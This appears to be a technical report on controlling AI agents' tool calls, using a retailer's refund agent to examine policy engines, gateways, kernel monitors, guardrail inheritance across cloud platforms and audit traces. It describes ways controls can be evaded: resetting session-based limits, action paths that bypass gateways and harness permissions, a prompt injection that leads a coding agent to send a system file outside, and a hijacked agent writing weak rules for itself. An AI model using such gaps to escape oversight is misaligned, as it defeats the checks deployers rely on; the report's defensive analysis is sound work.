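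To stop the second refund, the engine has to keep state, a record of earlier calls that it can use in later decisions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports on Dogwood, AWS's language for such rules, which AgentCore supports. A Dogwood rule could add up the refunds requested for an order over the past 24 hours, including the current request, and forbid any request that brings the total to $500 or more. The first request, for $480, would go through, but the engine would deny the second because it would bring the total to $960.

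Whoever writes a rule that limits a total has to decide whether it counts requests or completed calls. InfoQ recounts an AWS example in which an agent requests three $2,000 transfers at the same time, with a limit of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers lets all three through, because the total is still zero when the engine checks each request. The engine denies the third transfer if the rule adds up requests instead.

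A rule that counts requests still has a gap, because the engine keeps a separate history for each session. The caller supplies the session ID, and AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that a caller can reset a limit by starting a new session. If the retailer's harness starts a new session for each chat, a customer could do this without malice by opening a second chat. AWS's *Temporal policies* adds that a rule can look back at most 24 hours, and that adding or changing a history-based rule ends all active sessions of this kind. The next session starts with an empty history, so a routine edit to one rule can erase the running totals for others.

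These rules are also harder to analyse, because AWS's automated reasoning tools can examine a set of Cedar rules for problems but don't support Dogwood's history conditions. To limit refunds per order, the retailer would probably do better to check the payment company's list of past refunds before each new one, because that list covers every session and doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

### Correct rules with false inputs

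The £240 refund for the kettle was within the retailer's £250 limit, so the rule allowed it. The previous section suggested a better rule, that no refund may exceed the order's value, but the engine needs that value to apply the rule. According to AWS, the only context a Cedar rule in AgentCore can read is the tool's input parameters. The retailer could add the order's value as a parameter, but the model would fill it in. If the model copied the sub-agent's figure into both fields, the engine would compare £240 with £240 and allow the refund.

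A Dogwood rule can take the value from a more reliable source. AWS's example is a rule that permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. The retailer could similarly permit a refund only if the amount equals the total in the order record. The record for the kettle shows £40, so the engine would deny the £240 refund. The rule would also block partial refunds. To use it, the retailer would have to send its order lookups through the same gateway as its refunds, which it doesn't currently do.

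ACS has a similar weakness because it keeps no history of its own. A rule about earlier refunds works only if the harness includes them in the snapshot. If a bug leaves out the first $480 refund, ACS will treat the second one as the first.

*ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that tool descriptions can omit capabilities or side effects, so a rule that permits a harmless-sounding lookup also permits everything else the lookup does. The paper proposes examining a tool's behaviour and source code before an agent may use it. The retailer could run the payment company's tools with test data, but it is unlikely to get their source code.

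### When the engine itself fails

A policy engine can crash, time out or return nonsense. A system fails closed if it blocks the call in these cases, and fails open if it lets the call run without a decision. Posta's *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* describes agentgateway, a gateway that can query an outside policy server. Agentgateway fails closed by default, but an administrator can make it fail open with one setting.

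A system that denies tool calls by default can still fail open. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a plugin that denies any call no rule permits but has a separate setting for errors, with the options "throw", "proceed" and "deny". With "proceed", the plugin would block an unlisted tool while the rule engine was working but could let the same tool run when the engine failed.

Failing closed makes sense for refunds. If the engine is down for 20 minutes, customers wait, but the retailer doesn't pay out refunds without checking its limits. For a tool that only looks up delivery times, the retailer might reasonably prefer to fail open. It should then log each call that ran without a decision, because otherwise someone reading the records later might assume the engine had approved it.

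### Asking a person

Some requests are too ambiguous for a rule to decide. A $450 refund on a damaged sofa may be fair even if the customer has already received one refund, and a clerk can look at the photographs or phone her. Posta recommends suspending such actions until a person decides, rather than having the engine allow or deny them.

Approval takes time, though. If the retailer handles 2,000 refunds a day, sends 5% of them to a clerk and allows three minutes for each, the clerk will spend five hours a day on approvals. Customers also have to wait, and a clerk who approves nearly every request may stop reading them. The tests above provide little evidence about this risk. *Parallax*, for example, scripted the human responses in its escalation cases, so its results don't show how often a real clerk would catch a bad request.

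A clerk also needs the right information. The clerk who confirmed the £240 kettle refund had no reason to object, because her screen didn't show that the order was worth £40. Taking the order's value directly from the retailer's database and showing it next to the refund would probably have prevented the mistake.

The approval should also apply only to the action that the clerk saw. In an AWS example, an agent may sell shares only if someone has approved a sale of the same stock and number of shares within the past hour. For refunds, the rule would match the order and the amount, so that approval for a £40 refund could not authorise one for £240. Another AWS example makes each approval valid for one transfer, but counts it as used only once the transfer completes. With that rule, two identical refund requests sent at the same time could both go through on one approval, so the harness should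 wait for each refund to finish before sending the next.

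## What a control can see from where it is placed

A software control can check only what reaches the place where it is installed. Similarly, a clerk approved a £240 refund without being able to see that the order was worth £40. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) uses the Linux security term "hooks" for the places where controls are installed, and advises developers to put one wherever an application needs to enforce a rule. It adds that applications built on language models have many such places.

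Deployers mostly choose among four places to put a control: a gateway in front of the tool servers, the harness's own permission system, policy code inside the agent process, and the operating system's kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and a program must make a request to it, called a system call, to open a file, start another program or use the network.

### Four records of the same action

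*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) compares what a control in each position can read when an agent opens a file. Suppose the refund agent reads the retailer's returns policy from `/data/returns.txt` through a tool server and later makes the £240 refund. Suppose also, for now, that the retailer runs the harness and this tool server on its own Linux machine. The file column below follows the paper's comparison, and the refund column extends it to the kettle refund.

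| Position | Record of the file read | Record of the refund | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Tool name, file path, transport headers | Tool name, payment reference, £240 | The conversation behind the call |
| Harness | Tool name, file path, session and turn | Tool name, payment reference, £240, session and turn | Independent evidence of what the tool did |
| Policy code in the agent process | The text `/data/returns.txt` | The payment reference and the number 240 | Tool name and session |
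| Kernel | The process that opened the file, its parent process, the path | A connection from the harness to the gateway's address | Tool name, session, customer, amount |

The gateway's record is the best evidence of what the retailer asked the payment company to do, since it holds the request as sent. It can also cover the reply. AWS says filters at AgentCore's gateway can check the output of every authorised action as well as the input. But the login token sent with the request identifies the refund agent, not the customer, so the gateway's record alone may not show whose complaint led to the refund.

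The harness can supply that link because it holds the conversation. But it relies on the tool's own report of what happened. If the tool server answered from an old copy in memory, the harness would log a successful read even though no program had opened the file.

Policy code inside the agent process runs closest to the agent but records the least of the controls compared here. Toyoda and colleagues describe a design in which the policy engine receives only the argument values, so it would log "240" with nothing to show that the number was a refund. They are inconsistent about this, since they write elsewhere that such an engine can inspect arguments that a harness's permission mode cannot. The engine can record more if the harness passes it more, as with the snapshots that Microsoft's Agent Control Specification receives.

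Of the four records, only the kernel's shows that the file was actually opened. It is nearly useless for the refund, because the money moves on the payment company's computers and the retailer's kernel handles only an encrypted connection. A kernel record is good evidence of what an agent did on its own machine but weak evidence of what it did elsewhere. It is therefore more useful for a coding agent, which does much of its work locally, than for the refund agent, which does most of its important work on other machines.

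Kernel records are also noisy, since they include processes unrelated to the agent. Even a record of the agent's own process can be hard to interpret. Sophos, a security company, examined data from its Windows monitoring product to learn why AI agents were triggering its detection rules. Some of the agents' activity looked the same as ordinary activity on customers' networks, and some looked like an intruder's.

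### How guardscope tests a control

A vendor may claim that its control checks "every action", but its own log can't confirm this, because an action that the control missed leaves no entry. Toyoda and colleagues test such claims against an independent record from the kernel. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and group them into nine families:

- work inside the harness process
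- processes that the harness starts
- direct network connections
- calls to remote tool servers
- calls to tool servers on the same machine
- tool calls nested inside other tools
- delegation to sub-agents
- jobs left for later
- effects that don't begin with a tool call

The paper then describes eight designs. One has no control, three use a gateway in different ways, and one each uses harness permissions, harness permissions with a gateway, policy code in the agent process, and a kernel control. For each control, guardscope first examines the source code and predicts which paths the control can check. A test run follows:

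1. The test software sets up the agent and the control, and starts Tracee, an open-source sensor that records kernel events.
2. It issues one action that the control's policy forbids. The run continues only if the control refuses the action and a record of the refusal reaches the log.
3. It replays a fixed script of 15 actions through a real harness. No language model takes part, so every run attempts the same actions.
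4. It collects the control's records and compares them with Tracee's.

An action counts as checked if the control evaluated it, whether the decision was to allow or deny it. It counts as prevented if something outside the policy blocked it, such as a network setting. It counts as bypassed if it took effect without the control evaluating it. The software confirms a denial reported by the control only if the kernel record shows no trace of the action.

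Step 2 matters because a control's program can be running before its rules are in force. If measurement began too early, the results would show gaps that exist only during start-up. The retailer could run the same test after each release by asking for a £5,000 refund on a test account. This would catch a gateway left in log-only mode.

### Coverage by design

Toyoda and colleagues worked out the coverage of each design by reasoning about where every path leads. These are the totals:

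| Design | Checked | Prevented by other means | Depends on the setup | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Same gateway, direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, direct network access blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
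| Policy code in the agent process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel control | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Here, controls that cover more paths tend to show less about what an agent's actions mean. The kernel can in principle check 13 paths but can't tell a refund from any other encrypted message, while the plain gateway can read the refund in full but checks only one path. When the researchers sorted existing products into the eight designs, they found more gateways than any other type and only one kernel control that met their test.

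A score of one out of 15 may be less bad than it sounds, because the table counts each path once, however often agents use it. The list of 15 also came from discussions between the researchers and two AI models, so another team might have split the paths differently. A plain gateway could check every normal action of a refund agent that only calls remote tool servers. The other paths matter if the agent can also run code, or if a fault or an attack makes the harness do something its developers didn't intend. A retailer should therefore start by listing what its own agent can do.

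Adding a gateway to the harness's permissions leaves the number of checked paths at five, because the gateway only reads tool calls that the harness has already checked. The gateway adds detail about those calls. The paper also finds that five of the 15 paths bypass every design above the kernel, so combining those designs would still leave them unchecked.

The extra detail can still be useful. If a bug changed £40 to £240 after the harness had logged the call, the two logs would disagree, and the retailer would know where to look. A gateway run by the compliance team also keeps working if a developer loosens the harness's permissions by mistake.

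The table may slightly understate what the gateway and harness cover together. It marks three paths as depending on the setup for a plain gateway but only one for the combination, even though adding harness permissions shouldn't remove anything the gateway could check on its own. The finding of no added coverage is therefore firmer for paths that a design always checks than for those that depend on the setup.

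### Results of the test runs

The 15 scripted actions consisted of seven tool calls and eight other actions, such as writing files and starting processes. Harness permissions and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight.

For the kernel design, the researchers tested ActPlane, an open-source research system. It also checked seven of the 15 actions, but none of the seven that the harness checked. It allowed six and denied one. The seven tool calls and one other action bypassed it. Together, ActPlane and the harness would presumably have checked 14 of the 15, though the paper doesn't report a run with both.

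The gap between 13 paths in principle and seven actions in practice comes mainly from missing hooks. The kernel handles everything in those 13 paths, but a product checks only the events its developers have written hooks for, and ActPlane had no hooks that evaluated the tool calls. Thirteen is therefore the most paths a control in the kernel could cover, and a poor guide to what any particular product covers. ActPlane was also awkward to install, and its programs loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions the researchers tried.

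The results seem reliable for what the runs covered. With the plain gateway, the main harness (Pi) and a second one (OpenClaw) gave identical counts, and most of the designs above the kernel gave the same counts on two types of processor. But the script used only four of the 15 paths. The totals for the other 11 come from the researchers' analysis, as does every entry that depends on the setup.

An action can also count as checked when the control decided wrongly. The £240 refund would count, even though the gateway allowed it. The researchers say that they measured coverage, not security, and that a single denied action is too little to show that a control enforces its policy well.

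### What a kernel control can enforce

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, explain why a kernel control needs help to know what a rule means. They collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 software projects give to coding agents, and sorted them by what a control would have to see:

| What the control must see | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
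| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables |
| A single system event | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| A sequence of events | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

ActPlane can enforce rules in the last two groups, which make up about 45% of the total. Rules about file contents are outside its scope, and so would be a limit on refunds, because the amount is inside a message that the kernel control doesn't interpret.

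Even an enforceable rule is often too vague for the kernel to apply as written. "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't specify the test command, which differs from project to project. Of the 1,127 rules that concern something visible to the system, only 26.4% specified every command and path. Most of the others required knowledge of the project, and 9.4% depended on the current task, such as whether the user had approved a change.

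ActPlane has the agent translate these rules, because it has already read the project and the user's request. The kernel then enforces the result. To some extent, the agent is writing its own rules, but it can only add restrictions and can't weaken rules loaded before it started. A hijacked agent could write useless rules for itself, so only the rules loaded earlier offer real protection.

In the paper's main test, ActPlane detected 77.2% of 114 scripted violations, while three controls that work on tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. Most of the difference came from violations in which a tool call triggered the forbidden action indirectly. ActPlane also misjudged 18 of the 76 runs that followed the rules, or about 24%, usually because the translated rule was too broad. The tool-call controls did slightly worse on these runs. A language model judged the outcomes and the researchers built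 the test set themselves, so the size of ActPlane's lead is less certain than the lead itself.

The agent complied after 31.4% of detections when ActPlane gave only a generic denial, and after 97.7% when the denial included which rule applied and what to do instead. ActPlane slowed a replay of agent actions by 1.9% and a heavier job, building the Linux kernel, by up to 8.4%.

### Joining application and kernel records

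A harness log can show why the agent acted, and a kernel log can show what happened on the machine, but someone has to match their entries to use them together. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the distance between the two the semantic gap. The system it describes, from a team that overlaps with ActPlane's, collects both kinds of record without changing the agent's code.

AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. One eBPF program copies the agent's exchanges with the model at the point where the encryption library holds them as plain text. Another records events such as opening a file or starting a process. AgentSight then links a model's response to system events with three kinds of clue:

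- **Process lineage:** the agent, or a process descended from it, caused the event.
- **Timing:** the event followed the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching arguments:** a filename, web address or command in the response also appears in the event.

In one test, a coding agent followed an instruction hidden in a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second language model read the 37 and flagged the run as a probable attack. Across three tasks, AgentSight slowed the agent by 2.9% on average. The paper describes its links between conversations and system activity as definitive, but all three clues behind them are circumstantial. If one harness process served several customers at once, two refunds could happen within the same half-second, and the timing would not show which conversation led to which connection.

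The clues also fail when an action has a delayed effect. An agent may write a file that an unrelated program uses hours later, after the agent has stopped. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a label to each exchange with the model. The label passes to the processes, files and connections that the exchange affects, so it is still on the file when the other program opens it. In two case studies, AgentLoupe traced delayed actions to the exchange that caused them.

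*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) takes a narrower approach, keeping a yes-or-no marker for each process and file without reading the model's messages. A new process is marked if its parent is, a file is marked when a marked process writes to it, and a process is marked when it reads a marked file. When a marked process ends, its parent is marked too, even if no data passed between them. The marker shows that an event may have come from the agent, but not which request caused it.

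Both methods can create too many links. If a labelled process writes to a shared file that 50 other programs read, all 50 may end up connected to the agent. AgentLoupe has rules to limit this, such as starting a new label for each independent prompt, but Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often it adds a false link or misses a real one. Until someone measures these error rates, an investigator should treat its links as leads to check.

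More tracking also tends to slow tasks more. In AgentLoupe's tests, full labelling slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight. These are averages of five runs, and one task appeared to run 0.1% faster with a version of AgentLoupe than with no monitoring, so small differences mean little. Cui and colleagues report a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5% for Agent-Warden on other workloads.

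Security companies now sell products that combine the two kinds of record. According to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, Sysdig's early data shows about seven processes in the kernel for every action an agent logs. The figure comes from the vendor's product announcement, which gives no sample size or method. One logged command to build a program can easily start a dozen expected processes, so the ratio doesn't mean that agents hide six actions out of seven. At most, it shows how much detail an agent's log leaves out.

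Sysdig's better argument is that a mismatch between the harness log and the kernel record is itself a warning. If the harness logs a successful file read but the kernel record shows no program opening the file, something is wrong with the tool or the log. Sysdig also says that a rogue agent can't tamper with its kernel record. That holds only if the kernel and the program that loads the sensor are trustworthy and the agent has not gained control of the kernel, conditions that Cui and colleagues state for their own system.

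### Agents on a provider's servers

The retailer's harness runs in the cloud company's agent service, so the retailer can't install a sensor in the kernel. It still controls the harness code and the gateway, and can log whatever passes through them. What it can learn about the underlying machine depends on what the cloud company chooses to monitor and share.

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes detectors that Google runs over agents that customers deploy to its Agent Runtime. The service analyses the data in memory, reports a finding to the customer if it identifies an incident, and otherwise stores nothing. This limits how much customer data Google keeps, but it also means that a deployer can't examine an ordinary run later. The detectors would probably not report a mistaken £240 refund, because it doesn't resemble an intrusion. In terms of the four questions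 from the start of this report, a control may have analysed the run, but there would be no record of it to request.

AWS sells a sensor, *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring*, that covers operating-system, network and file events on its EC2 virtual machines and several of its container services. The listed services don't include AgentCore. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in August 2026 that AgentCore customers can choose between microVMs, which are small virtual machines, and a newer option called runtime instances. Both have the same observability features, so switching probably wouldn't give the retailer a fuller record. If the retailer needs kernel records, the safer choice is to run the harness on its own virtual machines, which it would also have to maintain.

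Some vendors say they can follow agents onto other companies' platforms. Sysdig claims to cover managed platforms that its customers don't own. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents* (2026) reports that SentinelOne's product reaches agents in Salesforce Agentforce, Microsoft Copilot Studio, ChatGPT and Claude. On its customers' own machines, SentinelOne combines the user's request, the tool server and the resulting process in one graph. It presumably can't put a kernel sensor on Salesforce's servers, so its view there must depend on what Salesforce makes available. A buyer should ask which records in such a graph come from a sensor and which come from the platform's own reports.

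Owning the machine wouldn't have helped the retailer in the kettle case either. The sub-agent called the product catalogue from the returns-checking firm's servers, so a sensor under the retailer's harness would have shown only an encrypted connection to that firm.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) suggests that the absence of a record is informative when the deployer forces all traffic of that kind through the control. If routing is optional, the deployer has to treat whatever the control doesn't cover as unknown. The retailer can force all refunds through the gateway by keeping the payment company's key there and nowhere else. The agent would then have no other way to make a refund, so if the gateway was logging properly on Tuesday and its log shows no refunds, the agent made none that day.

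## How controls from several services combine

If the retailer forces every refund through its gateway, it knows that the gateway's rules apply. It also needs to know how those rules combine with the ones that the model company, the cloud company and the payment company have set. Two sets of controls can combine in four ways:

- Both apply. The gateway checks the refund, the payment company asks for a person's confirmation, and either can stop it.
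- The stricter one wins. If the retailer sets a limit of £250 and the cloud company sets one of £100, the limit is £100. Cedar's `forbid` rules work like this.
- One replaces the other, even if the replacement is weaker.
- Neither applies, for example because each company assumes that the other is doing the checking.

The effective policy is what the combined services enforce on a given action. It may not match any settings page the retailer can open, and it can differ between the customer's message and the refund call in the same run.

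### Two filters with the same blind spots

Two filters checking the same messages don't always catch more harmful ones than a single filter would. If each misses 10% of harmful messages and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. If they use the same classifier at the same threshold, they make the same mistakes and still miss 10%.

According to agentgateway's *Azure AI Content Safety*, the gateway product can check a model's traffic with Microsoft's classification service of the same name, whichever cloud the model runs on. Foundry's built-in guardrails use classifiers from the same service. A retailer that put agentgateway in front of a Foundry model might therefore unknowingly pay for two checks and get little more protection than from one.

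A filter from another company is more likely to make different mistakes. Redpanda's *How Guardrails Work* describes a platform that runs its checks on Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, even for models from other providers. The customer attaches the guardrail to a model provider, and it then applies to all traffic with that provider. This would give the retailer a separate check on a Foundry model, but it would also add another company to the chain and cause more false alarms.

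### Override and inheritance in Microsoft Foundry

In Foundry, a guardrail is a named set of checks. The retailer can assign one to an agent and another to a model deployment, which is the instance of a model that it has set up in its account. Some Foundry agents are prompt agents, which a developer defines through instructions and settings. Others are hosted agents, for which the customer writes the code and Microsoft runs it. These are the rules in Microsoft's overview and in Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*, as they stood in June 2026:

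| Agent | Guardrail at the agent level |
|---|---|
| Agent with its own guardrail | Its own, which fully replaces the model's |
| Agent without its own guardrail | The model's |
| Hosted agent whose definition names a guardrail | The named one |
| Hosted agent whose definition has the guardrail setting but no name | Microsoft's default |
| Hosted agent whose definition lacks the setting | None |
| Agent built outside Foundry's Agent Service and registered in its control plane | None |

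Replacing the model's guardrail with the agent's can remove a check, because Foundry doesn't merge the two. Suppose the retailer's security team adds a check for personal information to the model's guardrail, and a developer later gives the refund agent its own guardrail without that check. The agent then runs without the check, although the model's settings page still lists it.

In an example from Microsoft, the model's guardrail checks user input and output for violence at the "High" threshold. The agent's guardrail uses "Low" at the same two points and doesn't check tool calls or tool responses for violence. The effective violence policy is therefore the same as the agent's.

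In Microsoft's example, the agent has stricter checks than its model on messages and replies, but the documentation makes this easy to misread. The overview's label for "Low", the strictest threshold, is misleading, and the same label appeared on Microsoft's page on severity levels in June 2026. The configuration guide advises customers to start restrictive, with higher thresholds, and then adjust downward, which would actually mean starting with the most lenient threshold and making it stricter. All of these pages describe what the filter does consistently, so deployers should rely on those descriptions and ignore the labels.

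According to the overview, an agent without a guardrail inherits its model's, and gets Microsoft's default only if the model uses that default. But Microsoft's configuration guide says that an agent removed from a guardrail gets the Microsoft default. An agent that never had its own guardrail could therefore inherit the security team's check for personal information from its model, while an otherwise identical agent that was removed from a guardrail would not have that check.

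Code that calls a model can also override the deployment's guardrail for a single request by naming another guardrail in the `x-policy-id` header. Foundry returns an error if no guardrail has that name, which is the safe way to fail. But the deployment's settings don't show these overrides, so if a developer chose a looser guardrail for one task, the retailer would have to search its harness code for the header to find out.

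Klymok (2025) attached a custom filter to a model deployment in an earlier version of Foundry and found that it had no effect when he used the model through an agent. A moderator on Microsoft's forum confirmed that he had set it up correctly and attributed the problem to how that version applied filters to agents. This is one user's case in an older version, but it shows that correct settings don't guarantee that a filter is applied.

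### Minimum standards that may miss the agent

An organisation can set minimum guardrails for every model deployment in an Azure subscription, an account on Microsoft's cloud. Administrators can exempt particular deployments, and a change can take up to 30 minutes to take effect. Foundry's compliance dashboard then lists deployments that do not meet the minimum.

Microsoft's guide to this feature describes checks on model deployments and doesn't mention agents' own guardrails. If the feature works as described, an agent with a weak guardrail could run on a model that passes every check, because the agent's guardrail replaces the model's guardrail, which is the one the dashboard checked. Microsoft still promotes the dashboard as a way to track policies across agents and environments.

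Registering an agent can also give the false impression that it is guarded. Foundry's control plane can list agents that run elsewhere, but Foundry's guardrails don't check them. If the returns-checking firm's sub-agent appeared in the retailer's list, that would not mean Microsoft was filtering anything it did.

### A hosted agent without a guardrail

The rule for hosted agents seems to contradict the inheritance rule, since hosted agents also run in Agent Service. The overview was probably written with prompt agents in mind. A hosted agent is the customer's own code, which might call several models, so it's unclear which model's guardrail the agent should inherit.

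Guardrails for hosted agents are also recent. Microsoft introduced them on 2 June, and teams previously had to build their own filtering, according to *What's New in Hosted Agents in Foundry Agent Service* (2026). A hosted agent deployed before then and never updated presumably still has no agent-level guardrail. Hosted agents became generally available on 9 July (Microsoft, 2026), so the missing guardrail can now affect agents in production.

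The model's own filter probably still works in this case. Microsoft applies default safety policies to all its Azure OpenAI models except Whisper, a speech model, and its sample code for hosted agents calls a model deployment in Foundry, so those calls should pass through the deployment's filter. This is an inference, because the guide to hosted agents doesn't cover the model's filter. By the same reasoning, if a hosted agent does have a guardrail, the guardrail probably checks what enters and leaves the agent while the model's filter checks each model call.

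The model's filter would cover less than an agent's guardrail can, and it has no checkpoints for tool calls or tool responses. For the four kinds of harmful content, it checks only the latest user message in a request and the model's output. In the kettle run, it would check the customer's complaint but not the order record or the sub-agent's answer, unless the harness passed these to the model as user messages. If the agent's code called a model outside Microsoft's cloud, Foundry's model filter wouldn't apply. Microsoft makes customers who use third-party systems responsible for their own content filters.

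### Google, UiPath and handoffs between agents

According to Google Cloud's *Guardrails*, every agent application comes with guardrails, which the customer can modify. Google's settings apply if the developer does nothing, whereas a Foundry hosted agent has no guardrails at the agent level unless the developer sets them.

UiPath, which sells a platform for orchestrating agents and other automated work, lets customers set guardrails at three levels. One checks the agent's prompts, another its exchanges with the language model, and the third the inputs and outputs of its tools. UiPath recommends combining them. This makes it clearer what each guardrail covers, but someone still has to set up each level.

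The level matters most when one agent hands work to another. Whether a check carries over depends on what the guardrail belongs to:

| Guardrail belongs to | Example | Likely effect after a handoff |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | Foundry | The second agent has its own guardrail, or none |
| A model provider | Redpanda | The checks continue if the second agent reaches the same provider through Redpanda |
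| An application | Google Cloud | The checks probably continue for agents in the same application |
| A tool | UiPath | If the first agent calls the second as a tool, the guardrail checks the request and the answer but not the work in between |

The last column is inferred from where each guardrail sits, so a deployer should test its entries before relying on them. In the kettle refund example, the retailer could get only the coverage in the bottom row, because the sub-agent runs on the returns-checking firm's servers.

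A handoff can also weaken checks when both agents belong to the same company. Microsoft's June update let hosted agents delegate work to each other. If the first agent has a guardrail but the second agent's definition doesn't specify one, the second agent runs without its own. The first agent's guardrail may still check the final reply, but by then the second agent may have issued a refund.

In Google's service, a triggered guardrail can hand the conversation off to a particular agent. If that agent has looser checks and can make refunds, a customer could improve their chance of getting a dishonest refund by setting off the guardrail. It would be safer to hand such conversations to an agent that can't make refunds.

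### Finding out what the effective policy is

The easiest step is to read back the deployed configuration. For a hosted agent in Foundry, the retailer can request the running version's definition and check that its `rai_policy_name` field contains the right guardrail's ID. It should repeat this check for every new version, because the guardrail is part of each version's definition and a developer could leave it out. The ID only identifies the guardrail, so the retailer also needs to read the guardrail's contents.

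The next step is to send a harmless request that the guardrail must refuse. Microsoft's example of low-severity hate speech, "I hate you! You are so stupid", would work well. A hate filter set to "Low" should block it, while "Medium" and "High" should let it through, so the test would also clear up any confusion about what the labels mean.

The tester should look at the error code rather than the wording of the reply. When a hosted agent's guardrail blocks a prompt, Foundry returns HTTP status 400 with the code `content_filter`, and the agent's code never runs. If the model politely declines to answer an insult, the reply returns with the normal success status, 200, and doesn't show whether the guardrail works. If the model's filter blocks the prompt, the harness log should show that the agent started and that its call to the model failed.

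A single refusal, like the readiness test in guardscope, confirms only that one check was working at the time. To test the check on tool responses, the retailer could put the insult in the delivery note of a fictitious order and ask a test copy of the agent to look it up. It should also test each agent that can receive a handoff.

Test requests cover only the paths that somebody thought to test. A developer may have added a tool without telling the compliance team, so the retailer should also search traces of real runs for model calls and tool calls that have no guardrail check alongside them.

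### How Traccia looks for missing guardrails

Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, present a system that does this search automatically. Traccia builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording traces, and looks for three kinds of evidence that a guardrail ran:

- a span that the developer has labelled as a guardrail
- a signal from the model provider, such as a safety rating or a note that a content filter ended the response
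- certain keywords in a tool's error messages

When a run ends, Traccia checks the trace for model calls and tool use, then adds a summary that lists any expected guardrails it didn't find. If the retailer's harness checked the customer's message but none of the tool calls, the summary should show that the tool-call guardrails are missing.

Each kind of evidence can mislead. A label shows that a developer meant a step to be a guardrail, but the step might not check anything. A hosted filter that lets a message through without returning a rating may leave nothing in the trace, so Traccia could report a guardrail as missing even though it ran. Keywords are even weaker evidence, because a tool might report that a request was "blocked" when a network fault stopped it. Traccia also limits traces to ten levels of nested spans by default, so it could miss calls deep inside a chain of sub-agents.

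Naik and colleagues don't measure how often any of this happens. Their evidence is one worked example and a comparison of features with eight other products. The example is a loan-approval assistant with one check for prompt injection and another for personal information. From the comparison, they conclude that none of the eight products has a built-in way to verify that guardrails are present and running. They drew up the comparison themselves, and it covers what the products offer, not how well they work. A better test would remove the guardrails from a known share of runs, then count how many of those gaps Traccia found and how often it reported a gap that wasn't there.

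The loan example includes a guardrail that stops a malicious request before it reaches the model, but the paper says Traccia currently works mostly in an "observe and alert" mode and leaves blocking by its own policies to future work. The retailer could use Traccia to find an unguarded refund call and fix the gap for later calls, but it shouldn't rely on Traccia to stop that first refund.

### One control layer for every platform

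Checking each platform separately takes a lot of work, and some vendors now offer a single layer of control for all of a company's agents. Microsoft's Agent 365, announced in November 2025, keeps a central list of agents, including those built with open-source frameworks or on other companies' platforms, according to TechCabal's *5 key announcements from Microsoft Ignite 2025* (2025). It gives each agent its own identity so that administrators can control what the agent may access, and it connects to Microsoft's security products.

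Agent 365 became generally available in May 2026. IT-Administrator's *Agent 365* reports that its list could by then also include agents from Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, in a public preview, and that it might later be able to start, stop and delete agents there. In November, Microsoft said Agent 365 held more than 50 million agents, according to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026). Nex Panamá's *Microsoft celebra Ignite 2026 e impulsa el «ecosistema frontera»* adds that Agent 365's policies now apply on individual Windows devices.

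Nvidia has taken an open-source approach with its Open Agent Safety Platform, announced on 28 September 2026. IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* describes the platform as combining agent monitoring, restricted workspaces and access controls under which no agent is trusted by default.

The best argument for a shared layer is that a company can't check agents it doesn't know about. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that security tools should be able to discover every agent in an organisation at any time. A central list also gives the compliance team one place to look for an agent's owner. Ben Beath, chief AI officer at the consultancy Avanade, said that nobody should deploy an agent without naming someone to contact if it breaks, and that companies often have no such person. If the refund agent began overpaying at 2 a.m., a list with the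 owner's name and a way to cut off the agent's access would be more useful than six separate dashboards.

But a list of agents can be incomplete, because employees install some, such as OpenClaw and Claude Code, on their own computers without telling the IT department. Microsoft detects these through its device-management and security products, a feature that was still in preview in May. This can work only on devices that those products cover, which would exclude the returns-checking firm's servers. The figure of 50 million includes only the agents that Microsoft knows about, with no estimate of how many it has missed. It also doesn't show how many of the 50 million have a working guardrail.

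A shared layer also concentrates trust in one vendor. A mistaken policy or a stolen administrator account could affect every agent at once, whereas separate controls would limit the damage to one platform. Microsoft sells many of the models, agents and guardrails that Agent 365 oversees, so customers would depend on it to report gaps in its own products. The compliance check on Foundry's model deployments shows how such a gap could go unnoticed even if Microsoft acts in good faith. Customers can check Nvidia's open-source code for such gaps themselves, but whoever runs the platform still has power over all the agents in it.

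The retailer could reasonably use a shared layer for its list of agents and their identities while keeping the refund limit in its own gateway. It could then check the list against the payment company's record of which keys have made refunds, which the vendor doesn't control. A key that doesn't belong to any agent or employee in the retailer's records would point to an unregistered agent.

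## Logs and traces that cross company boundaries

The payment company's records can show which key was used to issue a refund, but not which conversation led to it. Developers use traces to connect the two. A trace consists of spans, each recording one step of an agent's run. Developers can follow a refund across companies only if every company passes on the same identifier.

### A trace of one refund

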